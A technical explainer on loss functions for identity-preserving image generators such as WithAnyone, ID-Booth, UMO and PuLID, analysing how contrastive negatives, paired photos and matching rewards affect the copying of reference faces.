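The temperature $\tau$ is a small positive number that sets how much a given gap in similarity counts. One can read $p$ as the probability of picking the right person out of a line-up. With $p_j$ for the matching fraction of negative $j$, the slopes of the loss are

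$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial s}=-\frac{1-p}{\tau},\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial s_j}=\frac{p_j}{\tau}.$$

The pull towards the correct example is the size of the first slope. For the plain cosine loss, $1-s$, it is 1 at every similarity $s$.

With a temperature of 0.1 and two negatives with cosines of 0.3 and 0.2, the correct example contributes $e^7$ (about 1,097) at $s=0.7$, and the negatives together contribute about 27.5. This makes $1-p$ about 0.024, and dividing by the temperature gives a pull of 0.24. At $s=0.9$ the pull is only 0.03. The loss nearly stops pulling once the face is clearly the right person, which looks like a built-in protection against copying.

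That protection weakens as the number of negatives grows. Unrelated faces have cosine similarities close to 0. *ID-Booth* (Tomašević, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) measured an average of 0.02 between laboratory photos of different people. The table therefore uses a cosine similarity of 0 for the larger sets of negatives, again with a temperature of 0.1.

| Cosine to the correct example | Plain cosine loss | 2 negatives, at 0.3 and 0.2 | 63 negatives at 0 | 4,096 negatives at 0 |
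|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.56 | 2.98 | 9.7 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 7.9 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 3.4 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.6 |

With $N$ negatives at a cosine of 0, the pull drops to half its maximum when the positive's cosine reaches $\tau\ln N$, which is 0.41 for 63 negatives and 0.83 for 4,096. With 4,096 negatives, the pull stays stronger than that of the plain cosine loss all the way to an exact match, so the loss alone does not necessarily prevent copying.

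The negatives also affect the direction of the pull. If $g$, $r$ and $n_j$ are the embeddings of the generated face, the correct example and the negatives, all of length 1, the loss moves $g$ along

$$\frac{1-p}{\tau}\Big(r-\sum_j q_j n_j\Big),\qquad q_j=\frac{p_j}{1-p}.$$

Anything $r$ shares with the weighted average of the negatives cancels out. When the negatives are thousands of random strangers, their poses and hairstyles vary widely, so little cancels and the generator also learns to match the pose in the correct example.

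### How paired photos change the target

WithAnyone, the image generator that Xu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, combines a contrastive loss with a change in the training data. They blame the copying of reference faces mainly on reconstruction training, in which the reference face comes from the same image the generator has to reproduce, so copying it gives the correct output. *AnyPhoto* reports the same shortcut, with the generator pasting face patches onto the requested positions.

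To discourage the generator from copying its reference photo, Xu and colleagues collected about a million photos of some 3,000 celebrities, roughly 400 each, and used ArcFace to find the same people in 500,000 group photos. They can then give the generator one photo of a person as the reference and train it to produce a different one.

The earlier example, in which photos of one person lie 30° from a typical direction, shows how this affects an identity loss. The figures are the average similarity between the generated face and the target, assuming poses and expressions are unrelated between photos.

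| Generated face | Target is the reference image | Target is another photo |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference image | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Typical face of that person | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Face with the target's pose and expression | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With paired images, a copy of the reference face goes from the best of the three answers to the worst. WithAnyone uses pairs for only half of the samples in its paired phase, but even then a copy averages 0.88, while a face that matches the target averages 1.00. The ordinary denoising loss also stops favoring the copy, because a pasted face now differs from the target picture.

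A generator can match the target's expression only if it receives information about that expression. Xu and colleagues asked a language model to write captions describing clothing, gender, actions and posture, but did not ask for expression. When the caption omits a smile, the generator's safest output is a typical face. Training on pairs therefore discourages copying more reliably than it teaches the generator to produce a laugh when asked.

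### WithAnyone's loss

Training begins with 60,000 steps of reconstruction, followed by 30,000 with pairs in half of the samples and 10,000 on selected high-quality images. Throughout, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{diff}}+0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{ID}}+0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{CL}},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{diff}}$ is the usual loss for a flow model. The identity loss is $1-\cos(g,t)$, with $t$ for the embedding of the target face.

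To compute an embedding, a recogniser normally locates the eyes, nose and mouth and uses these landmarks to straighten the face. Landmark detection works badly on half-finished images, so Xu and colleagues use the landmark positions from the target photo, which lets them apply the loss at every noise level. Using the target's landmarks also trains the generator to put the features in the right places, and a face pasted in at the wrong angle should score worse.

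The 2025 preprint prints the contrastive loss as

$$\mathcal L_{\text{CL}}=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(g,r)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{\cos(g,n_j)/\tau}},$$

with $r$ for the reference image and $n_j$ for photos of other people. Unlike the standard formula, it leaves the correct example out of the denominator. The logarithm then splits into $-\cos(g,r)/\tau$ and a term that contains only the negatives, so the pull is $1/\tau$ at every similarity. At a temperature of 0.1 that would be a constant 10. Xu and colleagues describe the loss as following InfoNCE, so the omission may be a slip in the notation. If the code matches the printed formula, the pull never fades.

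The preprint is also inconsistent about the correct example, which is the reference image in the main text but the target in the appendix. In reconstruction these are the same picture. With paired photos, the main text's version would pull the face back towards the reference while the identity loss pulled it towards the target. At a temperature of 0.1, the contrastive term as printed would be ten times as strong as the identity loss. The appendix's version makes more sense because both terms would then pull the face towards the target.

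### Pairs and negatives have opposite effects on copying

Xu and colleagues trained versions of WithAnyone without some of these components. The full method's figures match its results on images of two people. Each similarity is an average over three recognisers, including ArcFace.

| Version | Similarity to the true photo | Similarity to the reference image | Copy-paste metric |
|---|---|---|---|
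| Full method | 0.405 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Without paired training | 0.406 | 0.625 | 0.239 |
| 63 negatives instead of 4,096 | 0.368 | 0.455 | 0.074 |
| Landmarks from the generated face | 0.385 | 0.549 | 0.175 |

The pairs lowered the copy-paste metric by a third and left similarity to the true photo unchanged. The version without them continued training with reconstruction, so stopping earlier doesn't fully explain the difference. But the appendix lists 10,000 steps for this comparison, while the full recipe has 30,000 paired steps, so the two versions may have had different amounts of training.

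Adding negatives had the opposite effect. Increasing their number from 63 to 4,096 raised similarity to the true photo by 0.037 but similarity to the reference image by 0.096, and the copy-paste metric more than doubled. This fits the table of pulls, where more negatives mean a stronger pull at high similarity. It fits the printed formula less well, because the number of negatives doesn't affect the pull in that formula.

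All of these versions include the contrastive loss. A small experiment with 1,000 training samples compared training with and without it. The identity loss fell faster with the contrastive loss, especially with the extra negatives. This suggests that the contrastive loss speeds up learning, but it doesn't show whether it affects copying.

Like WithAnyone, *AnyPhoto* swaps reference photos, but it uses a plain face-similarity loss with no negatives. On images of one person, its similarity to the true photo and its copy-paste score are both close to WithAnyone's. The comparison is rough because the two generators differ in other ways, but it suggests that swapping the photos can provide most of the protection against copy-pasting without a contrastive loss.

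Some users want the model to copy details such as hairstyle or glasses from the reference photo, so WithAnyone has a second, optional image encoder that carries them. Raising the encoder's weight increases both copying and similarity to the reference image.

### ID-Booth and strangers who share a trait

ID-Booth fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 2.1 on about 20 photos of one person. It extends DreamBooth, which ties a new person to a rare word in the prompt. DreamBooth also trains on images that the original model made for the prompt "photo of a person", so that the generator can still depict other people. Tomašević and colleagues reuse these images as negatives.

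They print their triplet loss as

$$\mathcal L_{\text{TID}}=\max\{\cos(\varphi(x),\varphi(\hat x))-\cos(\varphi(x_{\text{pr}}),\varphi(\hat x))+m,\;0\}.$$

Here $\varphi$ is a face recogniser, $\hat x$ the generated face, $x$ the training photo, $x_{\text{pr}}$ the stranger and $m$ a margin. The text calls "cos" a similarity, but that would make the sign wrong. If the generated face has a similarity of 0.6 to the right person and 0.1 to the stranger, and the margin is 0.3, the loss is 0.8, and training would lower it by making the face less like the right person. The formula is right if "cos" denotes a distance, such as 1 minus the similarity. The same example then gives 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.3 = −0.2, which the maximum raises to 0. The generated faces did become more like the right people, so the mistake is presumably only in the notation.

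With the sign corrected, the loss has a constant gradient with respect to the similarity scores until the generated face is more similar to the right person than to the stranger by the margin. The gradient is then zero, so once a face is recognisable, copying the photo more closely doesn't reduce the loss.

Tomašević and colleagues give a different reason for expecting less copying. A plain similarity loss can reward the pose, age, hair or accessories in the training photos, because traces of these leak into the embedding. Strangers often share such traits with the person, and they argue that contrast with these strangers removes the reward. The vectors bear this out for a perfect match. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are the directions of two identities and $h$ is the trace of a fringe. If the photo has the embedding $0.8a+0.6h$ and the stranger $0.8b+0.6h$, the loss pulls the generated face along

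$$(0.8a+0.6h)-(0.8b+0.6h)=0.8(a-b),$$

and the fringe has disappeared. If the stranger has different hair, with trace $h'$, the pull still contains $0.6(h-h')$.

In ID-Booth, however, such matches happen by chance, because the prompt for the negatives specifies only a person. A developer could create them deliberately by generating strangers with the same hairstyle, pose and expression as the person in the photo. Tomašević and colleagues did not test whether negatives with shared traits work better than others.

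They compared the triplet loss with a plain similarity loss from another method, PortraitBooth. The Vendi score in the table estimates how many distinct images a set contains. The false rejection rate is the share of generated faces that a recogniser fails to match to the right person at the threshold where it wrongly accepts 1% of strangers.

| Training | Similarity to real photos | False rejections | Vendi score per person |
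|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth, no identity loss | 0.406 | 28.6% | 7.3 |
| With plain similarity loss | 0.465 | 13.3% | 12.2 |
| With triplet loss (ID-Booth) | 0.465 | 11.0% | 13.5 |

The last two rows have the same average similarity, so their variety can be compared fairly, and it is about 11% higher with the triplet loss. But most of the gain in variety over DreamBooth came with the plain loss, which doesn't fit the claim that such a loss makes the images less varied. How far faces turned left or right varied almost equally under both losses, with a standard deviation of 33.2° for the plain loss and 33.5° for the triplet loss.

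Tomašević and colleagues also ran a test that does not judge the images by similarity. They trained a new recogniser on the laboratory photos, with or without generated images, and tested it on five public benchmarks. Its average accuracy was 57.5% with the photos alone. Adding 21 generated images per person raised it to 61.3% for DreamBooth, 62.4% for the plain loss and 63.6% for ID-Booth. Close copies of the laboratory photos would probably have taught the recogniser little, so the result is modest but useful evidence that ID-Booth's images vary in ways that help train a recogniser.

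### UMO's matching reward for several people

When a picture contains several people, the generator can also mix them up, and a reward for similarity alone may encourage this. Suppose the references show two unrelated people whose embeddings are at right angles. A face whose embedding is halfway between theirs has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both, so a generator could score well by drawing that blended face twice.

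*UMO* deals with this by first deciding which generated face belongs to which reference. It computes all the similarities and chooses the assignment with the highest total, using a standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm. With $e_{jk}$ for the similarity between generated face $j$ and reference $k$, the reward is

$$R=\frac{1}{MN}\Big(\lambda_1\sum_{\text{matched}}e_{jk}+\lambda_2\sum_{\text{mismatched}}e_{jk}\Big)$$

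for $M$ references and $N$ faces. The experiments use $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=-1$, so mismatched pairs do carry a penalty, as large per pair as the reward for a match. Training passes the gradient of $R$ back through one late denoising step, as in ReFL, and keeps the original denoising loss.

| Result | Similarity to own reference | Similarity to the other reference | Average of matches only | UMO's reward |
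|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two distinct faces, fair likenesses | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| The same halfway face twice | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |

In this invented case, matches alone would favour the blended faces, and the penalty reverses the order.

The measured effect is consistent with this. The researchers started from a generator called UNO and compared ordinary training on the same data, a plain similarity reward and the matching reward. Their confusion score compares the two generated faces closest to each reference, and a higher score means the two faces are easier to tell apart.

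| Training | Face similarity | Confusion score |
|---|---|---|
| UNO, before | 31.82 | 61.06 |
| Ordinary training | 33.94 | 62.88 |
| Plain similarity reward | 65.16 | 65.28 |
| Matching reward | 69.09 | 78.06 |

The plain reward achieved most of the gain in similarity, but the matching reward reduced confusion much more. On a second generator, OmniGen2, the confusion score (this time out of 10, with higher meaning less confusion) rose from 6.67 to 7.32 with the plain reward and to 9.04 with the matching reward.

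For a single person, $M$ and $N$ are both 1 and no mismatch is possible, so the reward is just the cosine similarity to the reference image. UMO copied the most in Xu and colleagues' single-person test. They also tested UNO and OmniGen2, the two generators UMO starts from, which allows an approximate before-and-after comparison.

| Generator | One person: true photo | One person: reference | One person: copy-paste | Two people: true photo | Two people: reference | Two people: copy-paste |
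|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 0.304 | 0.428 | 0.141 | 0.223 | 0.274 | 0.043 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.365 | 0.475 | 0.142 | 0.283 | 0.353 | 0.081 |
| UMO | 0.458 | 0.732 | 0.359 | 0.328 | 0.491 | 0.176 |

UMO's faces are a better likeness than those from either possible starting point, but they have also moved much further towards the reference image than towards the true photo. With two people, the penalty is active but copying still rises, as expected, because a face copied from one person's photo doesn't resemble the other person. UMO's training also used new data, so the reward may not account for the whole change.

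### PuLID compares outputs with and without the face

Before WithAnyone's collection of pairs existed, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued in *PuLID* against relying on photos grouped by person. Such collections take a lot of work to build, and most of the people in them are celebrities, so a generator trained on them might do worse with everyone else. The second objection still applies to WithAnyone, whose reference photos all show celebrities.

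Their alternative needs no second photo. They freeze SDXL and train only an added module that feeds in the face. In each training step, the generator runs twice from the same noise and prompt, once with the face and once without it, taking four denoising steps each time. The run without the face shows what the original model would have produced, and a loss brings the internal features of the two runs together.

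Let $Q_{\text{id}}$ and $Q$ be the image features with and without the face, $K$ the features of the prompt's words and $d$ their dimension. The main part of the loss is

$$\Big\|\text{softmax}\Big(\frac{KQ_{\text{id}}^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\Big)Q_{\text{id}}-\text{softmax}\Big(\frac{KQ^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\Big)Q\Big\| .$$

For each word in the prompt, the softmax averages the features of the parts of the image that respond to it. If the word "watercolour" produces the same response in both paths, this part of the loss is small. A second part, $\|Q_{\text{id}}-Q\|$, keeps the layout the same. Guo and colleagues gave the first part a weight of 0.6 and the second only 0.1, because a stronger layout term harmed the likeness.

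This method is called contrastive alignment, but it uses no negative examples and only pulls the two paths together. It works more like a KL penalty, except that the path without the face never receives the photo. That path therefore can't copy the photo's lighting or background, and the penalty discourages the other path from doing so.

A separate identity loss pulls the generated face towards the photo. These results come from DivID-120, a set of 120 varied portraits, scored by a face recogniser not used in training.

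| Training | Face similarity | Agreement with the prompt | CLIP similarity to the image without the face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.561 | 29.06 | 0.736 |
| Identity loss on a one-step estimate | 0.652 | 27.05 | 0.683 |
| Identity loss on the finished image | 0.761 | 24.91 | 0.624 |
| Identity loss and alignment | 0.733 | 31.31 | 0.812 |

Images followed the prompt less as the identity loss worked better. In the samples without alignment, the face filled most of the picture, and the prompt could no longer change the style or the direction of the head. Adding alignment reduced the 0.200 gain in face similarity by only 0.028 and raised agreement with the prompt above its starting point. Results on a second set of 50 portraits show the same pattern. The last column is weaker evidence, because alignment trains directly for the kind of similarity it measures.

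Alignment constrains the face itself less, because the face has to differ between the two paths. In Xu and colleagues' test, a later version of PuLID built on FLUX had a copy-paste score more than twice WithAnyone's. PuLID's target is still the supplied photo, and the small layout weight probably allows the model to copy the expression.

Lee, Chan and Yang (2025), in *Consistent Subject Generation via Contrastive Instantiated Concepts*, combine this comparison with negatives and use neither a reference photo nor a face recogniser. A user picks a random code, and the generator should draw the same invented person whenever it receives that code. Training compares three outputs $\hat x$, $\hat x^+$ and $\hat x^-$. The first two have the same code and differently worded prompts, and the third has the first prompt with another code. The loss is

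$$d(\hat x,\hat x^+)+\frac{\lambda}{d(\hat x,\hat x^-)},$$

where $d$ measures the distance within the area that the person occupies. A further term keeps the background the same as it would be without the code. The push away from the negative has size $\lambda/d^2$, so it is 16 times as strong at a distance of 0.5 as at 2. Lee and colleagues chose this form because the usual subtraction made different codes harder to tell apart. They also raise $\lambda$ gradually, since the generator otherwise tended to ignore the codes early in training. With no photo there is nothing to paste, but the method can't reproduce a given real person either.

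### Winners and losers chosen by a scorer

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) contrasts a preferred output $x_w$ with a rejected one $x_l$. Its loss follows from two formulas that appeared earlier. The best distribution under a KL penalty implies a score of $\beta\log\big(p(x)/p_0(x)\big)$ plus a constant that is the same for all images with one prompt. Putting that score into the Bradley-Terry loss cancels the constant and gives

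$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(x_w)}{p_0(x_w)}-\beta\log\frac{p(x_l)}{p_0(x_l)}\right).$$

This is the softmax contrastive loss with one negative, a temperature of 1, and the implied score in place of the cosine. Nobody can compute $p(x)$ for a finished image, so Diffusion-DPO (Wallace et al.) replaces the log-ratio with a measure of how much better the generator removes noise from that image than the original model does.

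The loss depends only on the difference between the winner's log-ratio and the loser's. If $\beta=1$, the winner's log-ratio is −1 and the loser's is −4, the loss is only 0.05, even though the generator has become less likely to produce either one, and the winner is just 0.37 times as likely as before. The lost probability moves to other outputs, and the loss doesn't control which ones.

DiffusionNFT takes a group of scored outputs, adds fresh noise to them, and trains the predicted velocity towards the high-scoring outputs and away from the low-scoring ones.

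When a scorer ranks the outputs, both methods inherit its errors and omissions. In the example of a user who wants a video of someone laughing, the frozen copy has a face similarity of 0.95 and the correct laughing video has 0.70, so whenever the two are paired, the copy wins and the correct video becomes the negative. The loss then trains the generator away from what the user asked for. If people who can see the prompt choose the winners instead, the copy becomes the negative, and the same loss penalises it directly.

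*JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026), a technical report from JD.com on a speech generator, describes DiffusionNFT training with two scores, word accuracy and speaker similarity to the reference recording. For each text, the system generates several continuations of the recording, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the spread across the batch. For the first few hundred steps, word accuracy has five times the weight of similarity. The ratio then reverses, because the accuracy score had begun to fluctuate without improving further.

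The later steps therefore reward similarity most, by which point the voice may already be close to the recording. If whispering lowers speaker similarity, as it did in the matched pairs in *Fish Audio Drama 3 Technical Report*, whispered outputs will tend to be among the negatives. The finished JoyAI-Voice 2.0 has an average word error rate of 2.51% on a standard cloning test, the lowest of the systems compared. That figure doesn't separate the effect of DiffusionNFT from that of the rest of the training, and it doesn't measure copied delivery.

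### Exploits that a fixed recogniser still allows

WithAnyone, ID-Booth, UMO and PuLID all measure likeness with a recogniser that stays fixed during training. Negative examples, which show other people, offer little protection against the recogniser's errors. If a faint texture in the generated image moves its embedding towards the right person, it will usually raise the similarity to the correct example relative to the negatives, and the contrastive loss rewards it as it would a real improvement. Paired photos don't help either, because the texture raises the similarity to any photo of that person.

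PuLID's identity loss made faces blurry, a mild example of a fault that recognisers miss. Guo and colleagues compare the blur with the reward hacking that Clark and colleagues observed. Face similarity rose under a recogniser not used in training, so the gain in likeness was probably real. Alignment largely removed the blur.

Negatives prevent a generic or blended face if they include people who look enough like the person in the photo, since random strangers are mostly easy to tell apart from that person. UMO's negatives are the other people in the same picture, so its penalty does little to discourage generating a lookalike who isn't in the picture.

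Even good pairs remove the reward only for copying traits that differ between the two photos. If both come from red-carpet events, the same make-up, retouching and flash lighting appear in the reference and the target, so the generator can still copy them without penalty. Two recordings of a speaker from one session have the same problem. To prevent this, a developer has to pair photos or recordings from different occasions, and test the generator on a pair that differs in the same ways.
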